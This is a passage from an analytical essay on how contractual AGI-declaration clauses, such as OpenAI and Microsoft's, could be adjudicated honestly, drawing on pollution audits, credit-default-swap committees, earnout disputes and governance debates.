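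A regulator would have worried about false denials instead. If admitting to AGI brought new duties or a ban, a company would profit by claiming it hadn't reached AGI, and the panel never checked that claim. Townsend also assumed that an audit reveals the truth, as it can when an accountant checks how much a business earned. But five experts could examine the same model for months and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

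### The members' own interests

Because experts disagree about AGI, whoever chose the panel's members could have influenced the verdict without corrupting anyone. Australian specialists responded to OpenAI's claims about Astra in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Suppose 40% of qualified experts think a model is AGI, and a panel of five decides by majority vote, with every member voting honestly. If the members are picked at random, the chance of a yes verdict is 32%. If OpenAI fills two of the five seats with experts it knows agree with it, the chance rises to 78%. If Microsoft instead fills two seats with sceptics, the chance falls to 6%.

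Members could also have had money at stake. An expert with savings in an ordinary index fund would have had little to lose. If $30,000 of those savings was in Microsoft, and Microsoft was worth $3 trillion, the loss of $98.5 billion in payments would cost the expert about $1,000. A former OpenAI researcher who still had $10 million of OpenAI shares would gain almost $1.6 million if investors added the full $135 billion of savings to OpenAI's value of about $852 billion.

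Conflicts of interest from possible future work are harder to rule out than those from shareholdings. Many of the people best qualified to judge a leading model advise AI companies, receive research money from them or might want a job at one. A panel member couldn't have pleased both OpenAI and Microsoft, so the temptation to please one might have partly offset the temptation to please the other, but only if the companies were equally likely to hire that person.

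A panel can have such ties even if it is called independent. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. People knew who was on that panel, so the UN had to answer questions about it. Nobody could have investigated the October panel's members unless the companies named them.

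Concern for their reputations would probably have made members cautious. If they announced that AGI had arrived and the model disappointed, people would remember the mistake for years. They could correct a wrong "not yet" soon afterwards by saying yes to a better model. Their caution would have favoured Microsoft. Some experts might instead have been tempted to say yes, since certifying the first AGI would make them famous. Those who had predicted for years that AGI was near or far would have wanted to be proved right.

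A verdict that AGI had arrived could have cost Microsoft tens of billions of dollars, so its lawyers would have looked for any mistake or conflict of interest that might overturn it, and OpenAI's lawyers would have done the same if the panel had said no. Unless the contract protected panel members from lawsuits, their safest answer would have been "the evidence is insufficient."

### The case for the panel

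The panel was still a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. Field thought a panel made sense because AGI was a vague term and an announcement could affect financial markets. OpenAI would have had to persuade people who didn't work for it, and a rejection would have embarrassed it while it was trying to attract investors.

The panel was probably also better than leaving the question to a court. The Information remarked that even AI experts, let alone average jurors, struggle to define AGI. Courts are slow as well. Musk's federal case took about 21 months from filing to verdict.

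The panel may have discouraged weak claims. Altman remarked in late 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI, but the company made no declaration, perhaps because it expected the panel to reject one. Altman may also have been speaking loosely, so the episode doesn't show that the panel deterred a declaration.

The panel's ability to deter a weak claim would have depended on who chose its members. If a declaration cost OpenAI $5 billion and success would save it $135 billion, a claim would be worth making if it had more than about a 4% chance of success. Suppose only 5% of experts would accept a coding agent as AGI. A majority of five randomly chosen members would approve it about once in 900 attempts, so the claim wouldn't be worth making. But if OpenAI could fill two of the five seats with experts who would approve it, the chance would rise to 14%, enough to justify the claim on financial grounds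 alone.

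## How could adjudication be designed so that honesty pays?

The October 2025 panel had several faults, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have exploited any that the contract did not fix. An honest procedure therefore needs several parts. Evidence for some of them comes from other cases where large sums depended on a verdict: pollution audits in India, contracts that pay out when a company defaults on its debts, and takeovers in which part of the price depends on later success.

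### A test that both companies accept in advance

Some models, like the one in the warehouse example, would meet OpenAI's definition if work were measured in wages but not if it were measured in jobs. Once a company has seen such a model, it knows which measure suits its interests. If OpenAI and Microsoft had chosen the measure when they signed the contract, neither company would have known which measure would favour it.

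Suppose the contract requires the panel to draw 1,000 paid tasks at random from an official list of occupations, in proportion to each occupation's total wages. Experienced workers and the model both do the tasks, and judges compare the results without knowing which are the model's. The model passes if the judges prefer its work on more than half of the tasks. The panel should draw the tasks only after OpenAI finishes training the model, so that OpenAI can't train it on them. The result would still have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the contract should also specify what happens if the model scores 51%.

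A fixed test can become obsolete, as happened after Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a medical robotics company. In February 2019 J&J agreed to pay $3.4 billion in cash, plus up to $2.35 billion if Auris's surgical robots reached ten milestones. Conditional payments like these, called earnouts, help a buyer and a seller make a deal when they disagree about what a business is worth. Eight of the milestones required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to grant 510(k) clearance, which is for devices similar to one already on sale. After the takeover, the FDA required Auris's main robot, iPlatform, to go through a different review, called De Novo, before its first approval.

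The trial judge thought De Novo approval should count as reaching the first milestone, worth $400 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The contract named 510(k) clearance, and the judges thought the sellers could have foreseen the change to De Novo and bargained for protection against it.

AI tests go out of date much faster than FDA procedures. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test came out. If a contract had used that test to define AGI, a court that followed the Delaware ruling would probably have enforced the definition, even if the test was out of date. The contract should therefore let the panel replace tasks that have leaked or become too easy to be informative, but not let it change the pass mark.

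### Choosing and paying the panel

The best evidence on how to choose and pay adjudicators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one would typically have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

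Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the state regulator. They put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under the new system for two years. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

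Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, for example, but the repeat visits found that 59% exceeded it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their emissions.

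These are large effects, but Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much was due to random assignment, the central fund, the repeat visits or the bonuses. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped.

OpenAI and Microsoft could easily have copied the random assignment and the central fund. They could have agreed on a pool of 40 experts when they signed the contract, put $25 million each into a fund, and drawn five names by lottery when a case arose. Neither company could then have filled seats with known allies or paid more for a friendly verdict. They would still have argued about who belonged in the pool, but before they knew which model its members would judge.

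The repeat visits would be harder to copy. Two laboratories can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare results, but if two panels disagreed about AGI, nobody could tell which was wrong. Paying members of one panel for agreeing with the other would encourage them to guess what most experts think. Checks would work better on the tasks that have a right answer. A separate team could rerun a fifth of the tests, and the organisers could include some older models, unlabelled, to see whether the panel rated them correctly. An AGI panel might also sit only once, so its members might not have future work to lose, as the Gujarat auditors did.

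No one has yet settled how to choose and pay the people who examine AI models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that companies test their own models, that qualified outsiders also assess them, and that governments be required to test the most advanced ones before release. A tax-funded government laboratory would come closest to the central fund in Gujarat. It would look for dangers, but a panel deciding whether a model was AGI could use many of its results.

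Rival companies have the skills to test each other's models, but they may not be willing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a report that the two companies were working on a contract for mutual safety tests when they dropped the idea for unknown reasons. He suggests they may have worried that a rival would learn where a model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy, or that a rival's written warning could later become evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic would also have been a poor judge of whether OpenAI had reached AGI, since it would not have wanted OpenAI to get there first.

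### Experts with money at stake

The people who know a market best often have money in it, and in credit default swaps they also decide who gets paid. A credit default swap works like insurance, in which the buyer pays a seller for compensation if a company defaults on its debts or makes its creditors accept worse terms. It isn't always obvious whether this has happened, so since 2009 regional committees of banks and investment firms have decided the question for the whole market.

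Committee members often trade the contracts they are judging. *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review for ISDA, the industry's trade association, identified this conflict of interest as the greatest risk in the system. Critics worry that members "vote their book", meaning they choose the answer that makes their own positions more valuable.

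The main safeguard is the voting rule. At least 80% of the members voting must agree before a committee can decide that a default has or hasn't occurred. ISDA (2012) explained that this threshold guards against control by either the buyers or the sellers of protection. If the vote falls short, three independent reviewers decide. The 2024 review found broad agreement that the committees usually got the answer right, although many of the people consulted were members. The committees were also quick, answering about 57% of 142 questions within 30 days.

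In October 2025 the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had to decide a harder case. Ardagh, an Irish packaging company in financial trouble, had persuaded its creditors to exchange some of their debt for shares and wait longer for the rest. The committee had to decide whether this counted as a default event once enough creditors had agreed, or only when the deal took effect in November. More than $3.5 billion of contracts depended on the answer, according to Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025). (Jones Day was the law firm that argued for the earlier date.)

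The EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations Committee Decision* of 21 October (2025) lists the votes by name. Four banks voted yes, and four other banks and three investment firms voted no. Either side would have needed nine of the 11 votes. The list doesn't include which members stood to gain from which answer, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone voted for profit.

The question went to three senior barristers. In the ISDA Determinations Committee External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025), they unanimously sided with the minority and ruled that the event had occurred by 7 October. Without the 80% rule, the seven firms in the majority would have won, and the buyers of protection would have had to wait for the deal to take effect.

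The case took about ten weeks, which is fast for a legal dispute but slow for traders. In the two weeks before the split vote alone, the upfront price of protection on $10 million of Ardagh's debt rose from $1.5 million to $1.925 million, according to figures in Alderson's *Ardagh CDS trigger referred to external panel after splitting DC*.

Some of the delay was avoidable, because the committee picked the three reviewers only after it had split. It chose them two weeks after the vote, and at the same meeting it added one of them to the pool of eligible people, according to a second *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025). All 11 members approved the choice, so neither side could have packed the panel. The committee had been even less prepared ten years earlier, when it split over the Portuguese bank Novo Banco and had no European review panel to send the question to, according to Euromoney's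 *Portugal problem stumps ISDA*. OpenAI and Microsoft, which may never have appointed their panel, could have faced the same problem.

An 80% rule would work less well for AGI. The committees reach 80% on most questions because the answers are obvious, but experts disagree about AGI. Suppose 40% of experts think a model qualifies and a lottery picks five of them. At least four of the five would vote yes about 9% of the time and no about 34% of the time. The other 58% of the time, the panel would be deadlocked and someone else would have to decide. A simple majority would avoid this, but it is safe only if the companies can't control who is on the panel.

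AGI panel members should therefore not own shares in either company, or work for either one for a few years after serving. This restriction would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. The barristers in the Ardagh case were independent, but they admitted that without data or expert evidence they couldn't judge whether an early or a late trigger was better for the market. An AGI panel would need engineers and economists as well as a retired judge, and it would have to pay them enough to give up other work.

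### Starting a case and getting the evidence

Only OpenAI could start a case under the October 2025 terms. If Microsoft had also had that right, it might have used it to escape the compute limits on its own models. Credit default swaps come closer to giving both sides that right. Anyone with a standard contract can ask a committee for a ruling, although enough members have to agree to take the question.

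But OpenAI and Microsoft might both have preferred that nobody claim AGI. To cover that case, the contract could have required the panel to test OpenAI's best model every January, even if OpenAI used it only in-house and nobody had claimed it was AGI. An annual test would have protected each company from the other, but not the public, because the two companies could still have agreed to delete the requirement.

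The panel would also need the power to demand documents and question employees. The credit committees are not a good example to follow here, because they have to rely on information that is public or that they can publish. In the Ardagh case, the committee didn't know which conditions of the deal were still outstanding. A panel with only public information about a new AI model would depend mostly on the developer's own account.

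The Auris lawsuit shows how misleading such an account can be. In a January 2019 call, J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, told Auris's founder that one $100 million milestone was so certain that J&J regarded the money as part of the upfront price. J&J didn't mention that a patient had died the month before in a study of a device the milestone depended on, or that the FDA was investigating. J&J's deal team had heard about this ten days earlier. The sellers learned of the death only after the takeover, and the courts later found that J&J had committed fraud.

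J&J owned the robots, so it could also affect whether the milestones were reached, and it would owe money if they were. The contract required it to work as hard on the robots as on its own "priority" devices, and not to act with the intention of avoiding a payment. Holmes, Halper and Crough (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, report that after the takeover J&J made iPlatform compete with its own surgical robot, Verb, then combined the two projects and cancelled staff bonuses for reaching some of the milestones. None of the milestones was met, and J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion.

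The sellers won most of their case because the court could compare iPlatform with Velys, an orthopaedic robot that J&J did treat as a priority. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, puts the final judgment at about $811 million. The judgment came in January 2026, about five years after the first deadline.

The FDA had no financial interest in the milestones, and the companies agreed that it hadn't granted the clearances. They disputed why. AGI has no equivalent of the FDA, so a lawsuit could be about both whether a model was AGI and whether the developer had held it back. If OpenAI wanted to avoid a verdict that a model was AGI, for example, it could leave the model's memory switched off or stop it before it could finish difficult tasks. An AGI contract could borrow the Auris comparison and require the developer to prepare a model for the panel as carefully as it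 prepares one for its biggest customers.

Finally, the panel should publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed. In the Ardagh case the barristers explained why they had accepted one of the winning side's two arguments and rejected the other, and why they wouldn't distinguish between important and merely administrative conditions, as the losing side wanted: "A test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive." Other companies can now plan around that decision. Publishing reasons would also make it harder for an AGI panel to avoid a decision by calling the evidence insufficient, because it would have to explain what evidence was missing.

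### Payments that change in steps

The measures described so far make a dishonest verdict harder to get, and changing the payments can also make it less valuable. If a revenue share of $10 billion a year ends when a model passes 50% on a test, the difference between scoring 49% and 51% is worth $10 billion a year to OpenAI and Microsoft.

The revenue share could instead start at 20% of sales and fall by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the model scores. Microsoft would then get 10.4% of OpenAI's sales if the model scored 48%, and 9.6% if it scored 52%. If sales were $50 billion a year, a dispute over which score was correct would be worth $400 million a year. The companies might still hire lawyers, but they would have much less reason to corrupt the panel.

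J&J and Auris used such steps. The largest of their ten milestones was worth $500 million, about a fifth of the total. When the Supreme Court ruled against the sellers on the first iPlatform milestone, they could still collect damages for four later ones. If the full $2.35 billion had depended on that first clearance, the same ruling would have ended their claim for breach of contract.

Badly designed payment steps can give the payer a reason to sabotage progress. In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million and up to $250 million more. Under the formula described in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton had to pay the sellers $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, until it had paid the full $250 million. Between $69.8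 million and about $150 million of revenue, Krafton therefore lost more than two dollars, net, for each extra dollar the studio earned.

When internal forecasts showed that the sequel would easily trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive asked an AI chatbot to help him plan a takeover of the studio. Krafton locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and fired the studio's founders and chief executive. In March 2026 the court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. It has not yet decided whether Krafton owes damages.

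The same problem could arise with the sliding revenue share. When the model scores 50%, Microsoft receives 10% of sales. One more point reduces its share to 9.8%, so Microsoft gains from the improvement only if OpenAI's sales rise by more than about 2% as a result. That seems likely for a much better model, but the companies should check before they sign. Some rights also can't be divided. Microsoft could hardly have kept half of its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API, although the contract could have phased it out over a couple of years.

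### Illustration: a deposit against false claims

OpenAI could also have been required to put down a deposit when it declared AGI, which it would lose only if the panel rejected the claim. Suppose that OpenAI knows whether its claim is true, that approval is worth $10 billion to it, and that the panel approves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

If the claim is false, OpenAI has a 20% chance of gaining $10 billion and an 80% chance of losing the deposit. Its expected gain is:

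*0.2 × $10 billion − 0.8 × deposit*

This is negative if the deposit is more than $2 billion ÷ 0.8, or $2.5 billion. If the claim is true, the chances are reversed, and OpenAI's expected gain is:

*0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × deposit*

This is positive as long as the deposit is less than $8 billion ÷ 0.2, or $40 billion. Any deposit between $2.5 billion and $40 billion therefore makes it unprofitable to lie and profitable to make a true claim. If OpenAI has to put down a new deposit for each attempt, every false claim would lose money on average, however many it made.

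The range narrows as the panel becomes less accurate:

| Panel says yes to true claims | Panel says yes to false claims | Smallest deposit that deters a false claim | Largest deposit that permits a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $1.1 billion | $90 billion |
| 80% | 20% | $2.5 billion | $40 billion |
| 70% | 30% | $4.3 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 60% | 40% | $6.7 billion | $15 billion |
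| 50% | 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion |

If a panel is right only half the time, no deposit can separate true claims from false ones.

OpenAI wouldn't be certain whether its model was AGI. With the 80% panel and a deposit of $10 billion, it would expect to profit from a claim if it thought the claim was more likely true than not. With a deposit of $20 billion, it would have to be about 78% sure. The companies could set the deposit according to how confident they want OpenAI to be before it makes a claim.

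No panel has ever ruled on AGI, so nobody knows how accurate one would be. Suppose a cautious panel accepted only 40% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A true claim would then be profitable only if the deposit were below about $6.7 billion, so the $10 billion deposit that suited the 80% panel would stop OpenAI from making a true claim. Setting the deposit near the bottom of the plausible range would be safer. Smaller steps in the payments would also help. If each verdict were worth $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion, the 80% panel would need a deposit of only $625 million to deter false claims.

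A forfeited deposit shouldn't go to Microsoft, which would then profit even more from a rejection. It could go into the fund that pays for the tests, as long as the panel members' fees didn't depend on it.

The deposit wouldn't stop a company from hiding that it had built AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI but expected a declaration to cost it $15 billion in new regulation and lost business, for a net loss of $5 billion, it would keep quiet. A deposit would add a 20% chance of losing even more by declaring, while silence would still cost nothing. The only remedies would be to let someone else start a case or to hold a test every year, whether or not the company had declared AGI.

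### Final offers, insiders and prediction markets

In final-offer arbitration, each side proposes a settlement and the arbitrator has to pick one unchanged. US baseball teams and players use it to settle salaries. If arbitrators usually split the difference, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, but under this rule an extreme proposal is likely to lose. Suppose the arbitrator thinks that a new model should reduce OpenAI's revenue-share payments by 40%. If OpenAI proposes a cut of 80% and Microsoft proposes 10%, Microsoft wins because its proposal is closer. OpenAI would have won with a proposal of 60%.

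The main objection to final offers is that they work for amounts and dates but not for a yes-or-no question, where neither side can propose anything moderate. The Ardagh reviewers had to choose "yes" or "no" as the better answer, and both sides argued as hard as they could. Final offers would therefore suit a contract with sliding payments better than one that ended all payments when AGI arrived.

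Employees know what a company has built, so they could reveal AGI that it had not announced. California's SB 53 already protects those who report serious dangers, and a contract could extend similar protection to anyone who told the panel about a hidden model. The contract could also offer a reward, as the SEC does when it pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But fraud is illegal, while building AGI without announcing it might break no rule. An employee could also honestly mistake a model for AGI, and a large reward would encourage many such reports. Employees who own shares in the company might lose more from an unwelcome report than they gained from the reward.

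A prediction market would let outsiders bet on whether AGI had arrived. If traders thought the chance was 70%, a contract that paid $1 if AGI had arrived would trade at about 70 cents. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have more reason to be careful than commentators do. But someone still has to decide which bets won. If the panel decides, traders will be predicting its verdict, including its mistakes, so the market price can't replace the panel.

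The market price could still help start a case. The contract could oblige the panel to examine OpenAI's best model if the market put the chance of a yes above 50% for three months, so neither company would decide whether to start the case. Either company could try to manipulate the price, though. If the market held only $20 million of bets, a company with $10 billion at stake could afford to keep the price at 45 cents. Other traders could profit by betting against it, but they would do so only if they were confident enough about a model they might never have seen.

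## Is it better to keep AGI out of contracts?

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress. This was simpler than adding a lottery for members, a deposit and an annual test to the October 2025 panel, which could have fixed many of its faults. If no money depends on whether a model is AGI, neither company has a reason to influence the answer, and they don't need a panel.

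A payment schedule that ends on a fixed date was a sensible way to settle who pays whom. But OpenAI also wanted the original AGI clause to keep its most powerful technology under a nonprofit's control, and the schedule doesn't help with that.

### The argument for removal

The argument for keeping AGI out of contracts is that the term is too vague to apply, that large stakes corrupt whoever has to apply it, and that dates, sums of money or specific capabilities can serve the same commercial purposes.

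A vague term can still work in a contract. Companies routinely sign contracts that require "reasonable efforts" or let a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change", and courts manage to apply those phrases. Judges can look at earlier cases, what similar companies do and the rest of the contract. A judge who had to apply "AGI" would have the rest of the contract, but no earlier case and no undisputed AGI to compare the model with. A Reuters column compares AGI with Justice Potter Stewart's test for obscenity, "I know it when I see it", and argues that a contractual dispute was almost inevitable.

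Large stakes don't always corrupt adjudicators. In Gujarat, better rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. But rules for a panel can't stop the companies from choosing what to publish with the contract in mind, while keeping AGI out of the contract removes that pressure too. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* reports that some people at OpenAI feared that publishing the company's five-level scale of AI capabilities might trigger the clause by accident.

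The argument depends most on the claim that other terms can serve the same commercial purposes, and this is convincing for the payments. Microsoft wanted a return on its money, and OpenAI didn't want to pay forever. The reported cap of $38 billion would give Microsoft almost three times the $13 billion it invested, on top of its stake. The cap also partly replaces the AGI clause. If a new model doubled OpenAI's sales, OpenAI would reach the cap sooner and stop paying, and nobody would have to decide whether the model was AGI.

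Microsoft and OpenAI had already used triggers other than AGI, such as the licence's end date and the compute limits, for parts of their October 2025 agreement. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met "requisite capability criteria".

### Four substitutes

| Trigger | What it measures | Who could manipulate it | What it misses |
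|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Time | Nobody can move the date, but a company can move sales or launches across it | Everything about the technology |
| Profit figure | Earnings under accounting rules | The company's managers and accountants | AGI that loses money or stays in-house |
| Measured capability | Performance on one kind of work | The developer, and whoever writes the test | Every ability outside the test |
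| Safety threshold | Ability to cause a particular harm | The developer, if it rates its own models | Economic value, and dangers nobody listed |

Even a date leaves some room for manipulation. Suppose a customer wants to pay OpenAI $5 billion in December 2030, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are still below the cap. OpenAI would owe Microsoft $1 billion of it, but might owe nothing if the customer waited until January. The contract can prevent this by counting sales agreed before the deadline. A more serious weakness is that a date doesn't depend on the technology. Microsoft's licence will cover AGI for four years if OpenAI starts selling it at the beginning of 2029, but will have expired if OpenAI starts in 2033.

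A profit test, like the $100 billion threshold OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted in 2023, is easier to audit than a definition of AGI. But a company can pass such a test without AGI, as Apple shows by earning roughly $100 billion in profit a year, mainly from selling phones.

A company with a very capable model can also fail the test because it spends everything it earns. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites Anthropic's share registration, which shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Under a contract that counted accumulated operating profit, Anthropic would have moved slightly further from the target while growing very fast.

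Accounting choices also affect profit. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over three years, it deducts $20 billion from its profit each year. If it spreads the cost over six years, it deducts only $10 billion, so its annual profit is $10 billion higher for the first three years, even though its models are the same. A company that built AGI but used it only for its own research might earn nothing from it directly. A test of the "ability to generate" profit could cover this case, but the companies would again be arguing about a forecast.

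A contract can use a capability test that doesn't depend on whether a model has general intelligence. For example, Microsoft's exclusive rights could have been set to end when an OpenAI model completed, without help, 80% of 500 unseen programming projects that each take an experienced programmer about a week. OpenAI would then have had an incentive to train its model on similar projects. That would be harmless if the model became a better programmer, but not if it only learned the quirks of the test. The test would also miss a model that transformed medicine and law but was mediocre at programming.

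Safety thresholds suit contract terms about danger better than terms about money. A contract could forbid Microsoft from deploying any model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity until outsiders have approved the safeguards. This rule would have applied to GPT-6 Astra whether or not Astra was AGI. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI rates its own models.

Outside checks are becoming more practical, though. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, and an AGI panel would have needed such rules too. But it is OpenAI's own programme, so a contract that relied on these assessors would have to guarantee their access.

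### What the original clause protected

The original clause was also meant to settle who should control AGI, and none of these substitutes does that. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* describes OpenAI's earlier rules, which kept AGI out of Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. In 2023 Altman told Congress that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring, quotes this testimony and Altman's 2020 remark that a successful AGI company might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

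The letter suggests that the nonprofit could have subsidised access to AGI or even transferred control of it to a government body. It could also have sold AGI slowly. Suppose the directors wanted only hospitals and universities to use it for the first year. If Microsoft had a licence, it could sell the same model to everyone else that year, but the clause would have let the directors prevent this.

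A fixed date removes this protection, because Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right and OpenAI starts selling that system in January 2027, Microsoft could use it for six years.

But OpenAI gave up most of this protection in October 2025, when it let Microsoft license post-AGI models. Siegler thinks Microsoft had "defanged" the clause by then. By April 2026 the clause was mostly about money, so removing it did little harm to the mission.

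The companies could instead have taken the money out of the clause and kept the protection. For example, the nonprofit could have had the right to withhold any model from Microsoft, AGI or not, for a fixed monthly fee. At $500 million a month, a six-month delay would have cost OpenAI $3 billion. Nobody would have had to prove that the model was AGI, and the fee would have compensated Microsoft for at least some of its lost sales. A fee that large might have discouraged directors from acting on a real concern, but under the old clause they would have risked far more, because it could have ended OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

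### Do the newer governance terms replace it?

OpenAI argues that its Foundation still controls the company by choosing its directors, and calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety.

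The new terms protect the public better than the old clause did in one respect. The old clause covered only AGI, so Microsoft would have had rights to a dangerous model that fell short of AGI. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of any model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

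The committee's authority, however, is limited to safety and security. It could block a model that might help terrorists, but it isn't clear that it could block a safe one on the grounds that nearly all the gains would go to shareholders. Not For Private Gain therefore concludes that the nonprofit no longer has a right to govern AGI as such. It calls this "a poignant loss", but recognises that the old arrangement would have been hard to reconcile with an IPO.

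Microsoft's licence is another problem. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and co-author of that statement, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could ensure that AGI was safe and benefited everyone while licensing it to an organisation it didn't control. He thought the new oversight powers softened the loss only somewhat. The October terms required "appropriate safety guardrails" for post-AGI models, but the companies didn't say who would decide what was appropriate, and Microsoft didn't mention guardrails when it announced the April terms.

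Critics also doubt that the Foundation will use the powers it has. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review published a year after the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. That month Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter has testified that the committee has delayed models, which is evidence against the critics' view, but outsiders don't know which models or why.

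The Foundation's finances may also give it a reason to hurry. Its warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, which implies a company worth at least $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will bias decisions about releasing models. This concern seems exaggerated for any single release, because the warrant depends on the share price after 15 years, and a delay of a few months in 2027 would probably have little effect on the price in 2040. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a more immediate incentive, since its 26% stake gains $26 billion for every $100 billion rise in OpenAI's value.

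Some legal scholars doubt that any structure of this kind works. Lévesque finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ultimately resolve tensions in favour of financial interest, despite their quite different structures. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, argued before the restructuring that corporate governance tools had failed to prevent "amoral drift" at companies like OpenAI and would keep failing.

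If these scholars are right, the new terms are weak, but so was the old clause. It protected the public only if OpenAI's directors were willing to cut off the company that supplied their computing and much of their money, and the public could not have forced them to do so. *Vow renewal in Silicon Valley* (2026), a post on the intellectual-property law blog IPKat, criticises the October 2025 version for relying on a private mechanism "with no public accountability". That criticism applies even more to the earlier version, under which OpenAI's board could decide alone. The nonprofit therefore lost a power that it might never have used, though the directors who fired Altman in 2023 might have been willing to use it.

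### What removal can't change

OpenAI and Microsoft can remove AGI from their contract, but it would remain in OpenAI's mission, proposed laws and investors' hopes. OpenAI (2026) still opened its public policy agenda in June with its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Whatever the two companies agree, Congress could define superintelligence in a way that covers AGI, as Sanders and Casar propose. Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived in September, months after the payments had stopped depending on it.

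Talk of AGI can also be awkward for OpenAI even when no contract is involved. Not For Private Gain cited Altman's forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 when it asked why the Foundation planned to spend so little. The plan was to spend at least $1 billion in a year, less than 1% of the Foundation's roughly $200 billion. The Foundation has practical reasons to go slowly, since most of that wealth is in OpenAI shares and it made its first full-time hires only in March. But a charity whose purpose is to spread the benefits of AGI will find it harder to justify waiting if OpenAI's chief executive says AGI is months away.

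Removing the stakes also gave Microsoft less reason to challenge a false claim of AGI. Before April 2026, such a claim could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars, and the company had lawyers who could contest it and access to OpenAI's research. When Brockman said "I think we're there" in September, Microsoft no longer had revenue-share payments to protect by disagreeing, and because it owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI, it stood to gain if investors believed him.
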